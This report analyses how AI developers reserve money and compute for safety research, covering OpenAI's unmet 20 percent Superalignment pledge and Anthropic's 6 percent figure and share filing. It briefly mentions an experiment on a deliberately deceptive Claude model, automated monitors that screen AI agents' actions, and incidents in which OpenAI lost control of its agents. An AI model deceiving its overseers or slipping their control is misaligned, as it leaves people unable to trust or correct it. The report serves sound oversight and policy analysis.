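# Independent oversight of money and compute that AI developers reserve for safety

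## What it means to reserve money and compute for safety

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and run them on very large numbers of specialised chips. Compute is the processing capacity of these chips, measured in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars spent. Some developers have promised to reserve part of their compute or money for work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. A company that makes such a promise usually controls the reserve itself, and its executives decide which teams get which chips. The protection a reserve needs depends on what else the company could do with it.

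### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier developer, meaning one whose models are among the most capable in the world, uses compute in three ways: inference, which is running its models to handle customers' questions and coding tasks; capability research, which is training stronger models and testing better methods; and safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) writes the division as x + s + i = 1, where x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for inference. Because the shares sum to 1, a company can give safety research a larger share only by reducing at least one of the other two. Gan's illustrative starting point is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for inference.

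Real figures are scarce, but Anthropic released some in 2026 in its S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. A developer's split can also change from year to year. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

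The three uses compete because the same hardware can largely serve all of them. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and tells investors that customers want more of it than it has. It cannot quickly buy enough to end the shortage, because it orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for capacity at short notice. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, and Gan points to a warning in the same filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit the company poorly if its needs change. Companies can also rent spare chips to each other, so chips reserved for a safety team could earn money elsewhere. SpaceX, for example, trains its Grok models in its Colossus data centres and also rents capacity there to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage from SpaceX's S-1 that Willison (2026) reproduces.

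Money is a different kind of reserve from compute. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but it was still short of compute. A bank or a trustee can hold money apart from the company, and that money will still pay for salaries, grants or chips in three years. An unused chip-hour cannot be saved for later, so a reserve of compute is a claim on a stream of chip time, which the company has to honour every week.

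A developer that promises a share of its compute also has to state what the share is measured against. In Gan's scenario, a developer's installed compute doubles every six months. If the developer promised a reserve fixed at a tenth of today's chips, it would still be keeping its promise a year later, when the reserve would be only a fortieth of its compute.

### What counts as safety research

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024, gives the widest list of safety work in common use. Part of the list is about making AI reliable: overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output, keeping behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations, understanding the inner workings of models, reducing bias, and preparing for failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or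 in the laboratory. The rest is about governing AI and limiting the damage when safety measures fail, and includes tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a model is inclined to use them, assessment of risks to society, and defences against misuse. Gan uses a much narrower definition, research that lowers the chance of humans losing control of AI. Reducing bias in a commercial chatbot would count as safety work for Bengio and colleagues but probably not for Gan. It is also unclear whether monitoring should count. Some safety plans need large amounts of compute to watch models while they run, and a developer that includes this compute in its safety figure will report a larger number than one that counts only research.

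Even with an agreed list, sorting actual experiments is hard. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from a forecasting group, gives two reasons to expect a regulator to struggle. The company knows far more than the regulator about what an experiment is for, and the classification is itself ambiguous because most research will probably mix safety and capability work.

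Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows the mixture well. In this method, crowdworkers judge a model's answers, engineers build a second model that predicts those judgements, and they use its predictions to train the first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described in 2023 how Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a deliberately deceptive version of the company's model Claude, to find out whether this standard training would remove the deception. That experiment is safety research on any definition. Yet the technique under test is also a routine step in making commercial language models, and an engineer who learned from the experiment how to do it better could improve the product too. An honest bookkeeper could enter the next such training run under either heading. (Gains of this sort, which the field calls capability spillover,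 also complicate any attempt to write a legal rule.)

Anthropic's position stretches the boundary further. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that the company tells investors it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. The argument is serious, since some dangers may appear only in strong models and nobody can study them in weak ones. But it would be useless as an accounting rule, because any training run for a stronger model could count as safety research.

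### Why a promise to oneself is weak

When a company announces a reserve, it gains some goodwill from researchers it would like to hire and from governments that might otherwise regulate it. It gives up nothing until the safety team asks for chips that other teams also want.

Anthropic's accounts illustrate how fast that cost can rise, although they cover the whole business rather than any particular pledge. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent $1.02 billion on serving customers, or a little over one dollar earned per dollar spent. A year later it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion, or nearly seven dollars earned per dollar spent. These are averages, and an additional chip serving customers might earn less. Still, a promise of compute for safety made in early 2025 would have been several times more expensive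 to keep by the middle of 2026.

Pressure also comes from capability research. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic tells investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Anthropic also says that safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments are currently unclear. Gan's model covers an 18-month period in which AI systems go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. In the model, each percentage point of compute moved out of capability research extends that period by about three days. Moving ten points would therefore add about a month, a long delay for a company that believes a rival is a month behind.

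A developer's promise to reserve money and compute for safety is weak mainly because the executives responsible for keeping it also decide whether they have kept it. The size of the temptation to break it matters less. A supplier that isn't paid can send an invoice and eventually hire a lawyer, but a safety team that gets less than it was promised has to complain to its own bosses. The promise is meant to benefit people outside the company, who usually see none of this.

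Executives have a respectable reason for wanting to keep their discretion, since nobody knows in advance how productive safety research will be. A fixed reserve might sit idle or pay for weak projects while better uses go unfunded. Gan tested something close to this objection by simulating 13 versions of how safety research might work and measuring how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing which version is true. In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, the probability of catastrophe under the fixed rule was within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed choice among the same options would have achieved. In the versions where it does, the loss was much larger. This is modest evidence, because the simulation uses assumed risks and presumes that the safety team actually receives its share. Still, it suggests that uncertainty about the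 research is a poor reason for refusing to commit at all.

### Six ways to divert a reserve

Diversion here means any use of a reserve for a purpose other than safety, including through delay or misleading accounting. It takes six main forms. Examples below that name no company are invented.

- Underpayment: the safety team receives less than the company promised. About half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's safety team told Fortune (2024) that the company never delivered the 20 percent.
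- Late delivery: a developer promises compute over four years and supplies most of it in the fourth.
- Redefinition: a developer short of its target rewrites its policy so that "safety" includes the spam filter on its chatbot.
- Relabelling: the policy stays as it was, and a manager books a training run for the next product under the safety heading.
- Inferior hardware: a researcher on the OpenAI team said that most of its compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips", in a *New Yorker* article quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work.
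- Borrowing back: a product team takes the safety team's chips for a two-week launch and still has them at the end of the quarter.

Late delivery may be among the worst of these, though it looks like the mildest. Safety knowledge reduces only the dangers that come after it, so knowledge gained at the end reduces very little. In Gan's scenario, where the probability of catastrophe starts at an assumed 75 percent, a constant safety share lowers it to about 58 percent. A schedule that puts safety compute first and leaves customers equally well off lowers it to 51 percent. A different starting risk would change these percentages but not the reason for preferring early compute.

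How a company counts its reserve determines which of these an outsider could catch. A count in chip-hours hides inferior hardware, because an hour on an obsolete chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. A count in arithmetic operations would expose it. A total for the whole term of a promise hides late delivery, and even an annual total hides borrowing back if the product team returns the hours before the year ends. Somebody has to look at what the computing jobs were doing to detect relabelling, because no total exposes it.

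### Five questions for any reserve

Whether anyone can stop these diversions depends on who holds which powers. Answering five questions shows who holds them, and the same questions apply to a company's pledge, a charitable trust or a legal requirement.

1. Who holds the resource? A developer that keeps the chips or the cash can divert them by doing nothing at all. If a third party holds them, the developer has to ask.
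2. Who defines what counts as safety? Whoever can amend the definition can empty the reserve without moving a single chip.
3. Who sees the records? A percentage on a slide is a claim by the developer. The records that matter are the dated logs of which jobs ran on which chips, and for whom.
4. Who can refuse a release or a change of use? A release is a payment out of the reserve. The power to refuse matters most for compute, since nobody can give back chip time that another team has already used.
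5. Who can punish a breach? The penalty might be a fine, a court order, the dismissal of an executive or a damaging public report.

A nominal overseer is a body that formally shares control of a reserve but cannot stop the developer from diverting it, either because it sees only the records the developer chooses to show or because it can neither refuse a change of use nor punish one. A board committee that approves the safety budget every January and hears nothing more until December is a nominal overseer. So is an auditor who can read every log but whose only power is to write a confidential letter to the chief executive.

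A body that can prevent one form of diversion may be unable to prevent another. Suppose a trustee holds the safety team's money and must sign for every payment, while the developer keeps the right to define safety. The trustee can stop the developer from borrowing the money back, but not from redefining safety to cover other work, because payments for that work will meet the new definition.

### The one-third target

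The best-known figure for how much developers should set aside comes from Bengio and colleagues. They ask large technology companies and public research funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on the topics they list and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They describe this as comparable to what the same companies and funders spend on capabilities, and contrast it with an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. The fraction is a judgement about proportion and is not derived from a calculation of how much research the problem needs.

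The one-third proposal by Bengio and colleagues leaves out most of what a standard for a reserve needs. It applies to budgets, which include salaries, so a company could meet it with a large staff and few chips. Its list of research topics partly defines safety, but "ethical use" could cover a good deal of ordinary product work. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require access for outside auditors and to monitor the use of supercomputers, but they propose these measures to find dangerous capabilities and risks. They don't say who would check whether a company has spent its third, and they propose no penalty if it has not.

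No developer appears to have adopted the target. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A third of that would have been about $2 billion, nearly as much as it spent on serving its paying customers. The Indian Express reports that, according to Anthropic, safety used 6 percent of the company's research and development compute in a sample week in July 2026, and 12 percent of the part in which AI systems drive the work. Those percentages don't show how close Anthropic is to the target, because they are shares of compute rather than of a budget. The company's S-1 does not give its spending on safety research, so readers cannot work out the gap from the filing either.

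## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI made its promise on 5 July 2023, in a blog post announcing a new research team called Superalignment. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and OpenAI gave the team four years to solve it for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. By the end of May 2024 both had left and OpenAI had closed the team. The four-year period for the compute promise ends in July 2027.

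### The wording

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, in different words. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI said it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to work on the problem of aligning superintelligence. The first version reads as a pledge to the team, but the second reads as a pledge to work on the problem more broadly, because OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. On either reading, this work was separate from the rest of OpenAI's safety effort, since the company described the team as an addition to existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on misuse, bias and disinformation.

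The team needed a lot of compute because it meant to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align its successors. In *24*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Filan (2023) asked Leike why the company had chosen 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike said the share had to be large enough to prove that OpenAI was serious, but that if it were much larger, people would doubt that the company could spare it and still train leading models. By compute "secured to date" he meant everything OpenAI could use then plus everything it had ordered. Filan also asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it bought more chips. Leike said that would depend on how things went, and that the team might need much less than 20 percent or might have to "go back and ask for more".

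Journalists reported different versions of the promise. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had not yet bought. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* gave the narrower "20% of today's secured computing power". Leike also gave an interview that summer to Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin told his listeners that OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources". A sceptical listener asked, through Wiblin, whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. Wiblin added that, as some people had pointed out, a fifth of the compute secured so far might end up small beside what OpenAI would own later. Leike did not dispute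 this, but he thought the fair comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge would increase by much more than three times.

### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report, gives the fullest account of what happened next. About half a dozen people told Fortune that OpenAI never delivered the 20 percent. They said the team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers can ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for unplanned projects. The sources said executives routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though its total never came close to 20 percent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor the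 company replied to Fortune.

If this account is right, the pledge did not change how OpenAI allocated chips, and the team applied every quarter, like any other team, to executives who also had products to launch. One source added that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. The team published a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but the same source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

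In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted with other members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had even more trouble getting compute after this, and sources told him that Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing in the company to argue for the team's share. One source disagreed about the cause, saying the team had been short of compute from the start, before the attempt to remove Altman.

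In the majority's account, OpenAI had a commitment that worked badly and then lost the executive who protected it, while in the dissenter's account the commitment never worked at all. Both could be true if the team was short of compute in the summer and even shorter by the winter. An allocation that depends on one executive's popularity can disappear in a weekend, so neither account supports the idea that the compute was actually reserved.

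Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. This approach moved effort away from the problem for which OpenAI had pledged the compute, though it may have been a sensible choice of research.

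No figure for the team's share appeared until April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker*, in passages that thezvi quotes, that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. Only one researcher is the source for the claim that most of this was on the oldest cluster. Farrow and Marantz also reported that Leike complained to Murati, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, she contradicted Leike's account of how OpenAI had picked the number.

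Nearly all of this evidence comes from unnamed sources. Kahn's six and the *New Yorker*'s four may overlap, so they can't be counted as ten. Leike, the main named witness, confirmed a shortage without giving a percentage, and Kahn cites no allocation records. Several of the sources had also just watched their team fall apart, which could have biased their memories. In the evidence's favour, Kahn's dissenting source agreed with the rest that the team never got anything near a fifth. The sources also took a risk by speaking. They told Kahn that they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, leavers who criticised it could lose their shares. (Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known of the clause.) The team therefore very likely received only a small fraction of the promised 20 percent,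 though the figure of 1 to 2 percent is less certain.

### OpenAI's answer

In a letter to OpenAI on 22 July 2024, five US senators first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked it to describe the steps if so, and to give the actual percentage if not. The senators cited OpenAI's announcement, but their paraphrase left out the words "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety.

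Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. He added that OpenAI had always meant this compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that it continued to uphold the commitment. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had delivered so far or when it would deliver the rest. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) then summarised the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, so readers could easily have believed that the company was devoting a fifth of all its compute to safety.

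OpenAI has a stronger case than its critics usually allow that the pledged compute was not only for the Superalignment team. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team might use much of it to scale up a method his team had developed. So even if the Superalignment team received little compute, that does not prove OpenAI fell short of its pledge. Other teams could have been using the rest for superintelligence alignment, although OpenAI has not named any that did.

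Kwon's description of the purpose is much harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and listed its work on ChatGPT, misuse and bias separately. A year later, in one sentence of a letter, Kwon described the same promise as one to "AI safety", which covers all of that work. Redefining the promise this way is a form of diversion, because compute spent on stopping a chatbot from producing slurs could then count towards the 20 percent.

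OpenAI could also argue that the team was not ready to use a fifth of the compute. The plan called for the heaviest use of compute at the end, once there was an automated researcher to run, and Leike said in 2023 that his team still had a lot to learn about using the compute wisely. Leaving thousands of chips idle while 25 people designed experiments would have been wasteful. But the team reportedly kept asking for more compute and being refused, which shows that it had experiments to run and that executives preferred to use the chips for something else.

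OpenAI's later statements do not make clear what it thinks it owes. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' published policies, an OpenAI safety page repeats the 20 percent commitment without defining how compute is measured, what period the commitment covers or who verifies it. The date of that page is unclear. Tech Brew notes that when the *New Yorker*'s reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." In its November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and points to the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models that September. The statement does not mention the pledge or promise any share of compute.

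### Three schedules from one sentence

Kahn's source on the missing metrics said the team did not know whether the promise meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and then the bulk in the fourth. The table uses a hypothetical example to show how much the schedule matters, giving safety's share of each year's total compute under each one. It assumes that the compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023 could do 100 units of work in a year and that the company's total then doubled every year.

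| Year | Total compute | 20 units a year | 5 units a year | 1, 1, 1, then 17 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2024 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 2026 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four years | 1,500 units | 80 units (5.3%) | 20 units (1.3%) | 20 units (1.3%) |

If "compute" means hardware, safety researchers get twenty units a year, because OpenAI sets aside a fifth of the chips it has secured and leaves them with those researchers for four years. Leike's explanation supports this reading, since what a company has access to or has put in purchase orders is chips and rented capacity. Most people who understood "to date" probably took the promise this way.

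The promise comes to five units a year if "compute" means a fixed amount of processing. OpenAI would then set aside a fifth of one year's processing and use it in four equal yearly parts. This reading sounds legalistic, but a 2023 conversation gives it some support. Wiblin asked Leike what would happen "if you use up this 20%", and Leike answered that he could make a strong case for more. Wiblin's wording fits a fixed amount of processing, because a fifth of a cluster of chips would remain available after each use.

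The schedule of 1, 1, 1 and 17 delivers the same 20 units, but mostly in the last year. The phrase "over the next four years" sets only an end date, so a company could wait until the last quarter and still comply with the wording. OpenAI could even give a scientific reason for the delay, since its plan called for using the most compute late.

All of these schedules fall far short of a fifth of all the compute OpenAI owned each year, which is what a casual reader would have expected. That would be 20, 40, 80 and 160 units, or 300 in all, 15 times either of the smaller totals.

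In the table, the reported 1 to 2 percent would come to 1 or 2 units in the first year. That would badly break a promise of 20 units a year and also break a promise of 5, but OpenAI would be exactly on time under the late schedule. So even if every source is right about the amounts, nobody can prove from the wording before July 2027 that OpenAI has broken its promise.

By then, keeping the promise would also take only a small share of compute. In the example, a company that had delivered nothing for three years could deliver all 20 units with 2.5 percent of its fourth year's compute. If its total doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, about 0.3 percent would be enough. This growth is another reason to deliver a fixed reserve early, while it is still a substantial share of the company's compute.

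Kwon's wider definition makes the promise even easier to meet. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its riskiest work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by whatever it covers. That figure is unrelated to the pledge, but monitoring is arguably AI safety. If such a system covered an eighth of the 800 units in the example's fourth year, it would use 20 units, and OpenAI could declare the smaller version of its pledge fulfilled without running any experiments on superintelligence. The wording of Kwon's letter would allow this, though there is no sign that OpenAI counts monitoring this way.

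### A version that an outsider could test

OpenAI could have filled most of these gaps with a page of text. The version below keeps the promise at its original size, interpreted as a share of hardware, and adds seven terms that an outsider would need to check it. The numbers in the last three rows are illustrative, and other values might work as well.

| Term | In July 2023 | A testable version |
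|---|---|---|
| Unit | "compute" | The arithmetic operations that the reserved chips can perform at their rated speed while researchers have the use of them |
| Base | "secured to date" | All capacity that OpenAI owned, rented or had on order on 5 July 2023, in a figure that an outside accountant certifies |
| Schedule | "over the next four years" | In each of 16 quarters, a fifth of whatever part of the base is running, with no postponement |
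| Hardware grade | Not stated | The same mix of old and new chips that OpenAI uses to train its leading models |
| Recipient | "this effort", or the problem of superintelligence alignment | The Superalignment team, and other teams only for alignment projects that its leaders approve in writing |
| Record | None | A log of every hour offered, used, requested and refused, and a certified public statement within 30 days of each quarter's end |
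| Remedy | None | Repayment of a shortfall in the next quarter with a quarter more on top; after two short quarters, the rental price of the missing compute goes to outside alignment researchers, and a named outside body can sue for it |

The base includes chips on order because Leike said it did. OpenAI could not hand over in July 2023 a chip that would arrive in 2024, so each quarter's share is tied to the part of the base already running. An accountant can certify the base without publishing it, so OpenAI need not tell competitors how many chips it owns. The public statement would give only the percentage of the obligation that OpenAI had met.

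A promise of compute should specify the hardware grade even if it counts compute in arithmetic operations. Such a count accounts for the lower speed of old chips, but a large number of slow chips can match the total of a few fast ones and still be useless for an experiment on the company's largest model, which needs many fast chips with fast connections between them. A researcher who complains about "the worst chips" may be describing this problem.

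The recipient term is a compromise. It lets a team that is good at scaling run the big jobs, as Leike wanted, but leaves that decision to people whose work depends on the reserve. Those people could hoard chips, so the log records hours offered as well as hours used, and the team should be able to hand spare hours back for a stated period. An honest record would then show whether the team didn't need its compute or executives turned it away, which outsiders still cannot determine about 2023.

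If events happened as the sources describe, this version would have quickly caused trouble for OpenAI. The first quarter ended in September 2023, so the public statement would have been due by the end of October, some weeks before the fight over Altman. A second short quarter would have ended in December and triggered the payment early in 2024, while Leike and his team were still at the company. The *New Yorker* put the potential value of the pledge at more than a billion dollars. A billion dollars spread evenly over 16 quarters is about $60 million a quarter, so a company delivering a tenth of what it owed would have had to pay over $50 million for each missed quarter.

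OpenAI would probably have refused to sign such an agreement, and a strict version might have led to no pledge at all. Leike reminded Wiblin that nobody had forced the company to make the commitment. Given the choice between a vague promise of 20 percent and an enforceable one, a developer will choose the vague one or promise a smaller share. But an enforceable 5 percent would have given the team more than twice what it reportedly got.

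### Who could have enforced it

OpenAI controlled the chips, decided what counted as work on the problem, kept the only records and ruled on each request for more compute. The penalty for falling short was bad publicity, which came after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

The researchers had the strongest interest in the pledge. Leike told the *New Yorker* that it had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that some of them stayed at OpenAI partly because of it. A lawyer might try to base a claim on that reliance, but would first have to show what the company had promised and to whom, and the announcement is ambiguous on both points. In practice, the researchers could resign or complain to McGrew and Murati, who were turning them down.

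OpenAI's board could have ordered the executives, who answered to it, to deliver the promised compute, but that was a power to manage the company and gave outsiders no rights. The senators could ask questions and publish them, but they received a vague answer and had set no penalty for one.

State attorneys general have more power, though they gained their main power over OpenAI after the team had closed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the company's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose. The campaign considers the most important concession to be a duty on directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security. An attorney general might argue that directors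 breach that duty if they deny safety research the resources it needs. That argument would concern how the directors reached their decision, and winning it would not entitle anyone to a fifth of the compute. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* connects the lawsuit with incidents in which the company lost control of its AI agents.

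## Anthropic's published figures for safety compute

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI did by publishing the percentage of compute that safety work actually used. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic posted on 17 September 2026, reports that in one sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of research and development compute, and about 12 percent of the part in which AI systems drove the work. The post covers what AI companies could tell the public about how much of their research AI systems perform, how well people oversee those systems, and how the companies divide their compute.

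These figures describe a single week and set no minimum. If the share fell to 3 percent next July, Anthropic would not have broken a promise. But anyone checking a promised share would need figures like these, so how Anthropic arrived at them matters.

### The sample week

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July. It describes the 12 percent as the share of research compute used by AI-driven work, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, instead describes it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and The Indian Express agree with Soni, and their reading is very probably right.

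On that reading, safety took 6 percent of all research compute and 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven work. If AI-driven work used a quarter of all research compute, safety's 12 percent of that quarter would be 3 points of the total. The other 3 points would come from the remaining three quarters, where safety's share would be only 4 percent. AI-driven work cannot have used much more than half of the research compute, because 12 percent of anything larger would exceed 6 percent of the whole. Safety work also relied on AI-driven research about twice as heavily as Anthropic's research did in general, perhaps because safety experiments suit AI agents well, or because people still direct the largest training runs, which are capability work.

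A single week can also be unusual. For example, safety might use 6 of every 100 research chips while a large training run uses 40. If the run ends and Anthropic moves those 40 chips to serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent, although the safety team has no more chips than before. A company that could choose its sample week could therefore pick one in which safety's share looks high. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, but a series of weekly figures would remove the doubt.

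### Who decided what was safety

Anthropic produced the estimate itself. A cluster's records can show who started a job, how many chips it used and for how long, but somebody has to decide what the job was for. According to Gan, Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for that one week, so the figure did not come from a safety account that it keeps all year.

Soni reports that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If such work used another 10 percent of research compute, splitting it evenly would have raised the reported figure to 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would have raised it to 16 percent. A company trying to inflate its figure would have chosen one of those methods, so the rule counts in Anthropic's favour. But the rule applies only to work that advanced both equally. Someone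 still has to judge whether a mixed job leans towards safety, and a slightly more generous judgement could presumably count the whole job as safety.

The figure would also grow if a developer counted monitoring as safety work. In August Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. That month the monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. According to Business Today, a second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. This monitoring takes compute, and the amount probably grows with the number of agents.

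The compute share can also understate a company's safety effort. According to Business Today, Anthropic points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Ten researchers who spend a year reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception may use very few chips. Anthropic also acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for making these measurements, so a rival that reported 8 percent would not necessarily be devoting a larger share to safety than Anthropic with its 6 percent.

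Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and expects them to monitor figures like these. An evaluator could label a random sample of jobs without seeing Anthropic's labels, then compare the two sets to find out how often two honest people disagree. If they disagreed about 5 percent of jobs, a reported figure of 6 percent would not be very informative, because the disagreement would be almost as large as the figure itself.

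### The accounts in the share filing

Anthropic publicly filed its S-1, which describes the same compute in dollars, on 26 October 2026, five weeks after the post on measurements. In a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic tells investors that it plans and assesses its shared compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Accounts kept that way have no separate line for safety, so investors could not use them to detect a diversion. Anthropic may still have the underlying records, since a company that schedules jobs on scarce chips has to know which jobs are running. The July exercise suggests that it can sort a week of jobs by purpose. It could presumably do the same every week, more easily and reliably if researchers had to state a purpose when they started a job. Gan concludes that AI companies do not yet keep the accounts an audit of safety compute would need.

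The press has reported since September, when Reuters saw a confidential draft, that the filing gives no figure for safety spending. The public version appears to give none either. Gan takes many of the paper's numbers about Anthropic from the public version, but the safety share from the September post. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a registration statement, so a safety figure there would have carried more weight than one in a blog post.

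Anthropic may have had a reason to tell investors little about safety costs. thezvi, who read the S-1 closely, thinks the company wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible and played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, a high share of resources for safety reassures governments and researchers, but investors may see it as money that earns nothing. A company that reports to both groups has some reason to leave the figure vague.

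### From 6 percent of research to about 4 percent of everything

The S-1 makes it possible to estimate the share of Anthropic's total compute that goes to safety. The table uses the filing's totals and Tom's Hardware's estimates for the first half of 2026, and applies the July figure of 6 percent to two versions of the research total.

| | Cost, first half of 2026 | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
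| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 100% |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |
| Safety, as 6% of everything except paying customers | $0.39 billion | 4.4% |
| Safety, as 6% of training, research and internal use | $0.36 billion | 4.0% |

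The second version is better, because people who use Claude for free are not doing AI research. In both versions, safety is about 4 percent of the total, or somewhat under $400 million in six months. For every dollar Anthropic spent on compute for safety, it spent up to about six dollars serving paying customers.

This estimate combines spending for the half-year that ended on 30 June with safety's share in a sample week that began on 13 July. Gan puts Anthropic's compute cost at $5.56 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $3.39 billion for the first, a rise of nearly two thirds. At the second quarter's rate, a week of compute cost about $430 million, and 4 percent of that is $17 million. The July week probably cost more. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether safety's share was the same in the first half of the year as in July.

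The units also differ, because a share of compute measures use, while the dollars in the accounts depend on what Anthropic pays for each kind of chip and on whether the chip is busy. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and does not disclose the split. If its safety researchers mostly used cheaper chips, they would account for less than 6 percent of the research bill even if they used 6 percent of the chip-hours.

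Internal use could also include work that has little to do with research, such as an Anthropic lawyer asking Claude to summarise a contract. If a tenth of the $5.93 billion went on work like that, safety's share of total compute would fall to about 3.6 percent. A more generous rule for mixed work would raise the share. Four percent is therefore a reasonable central guess, but it could easily be wrong by a point or more either way.

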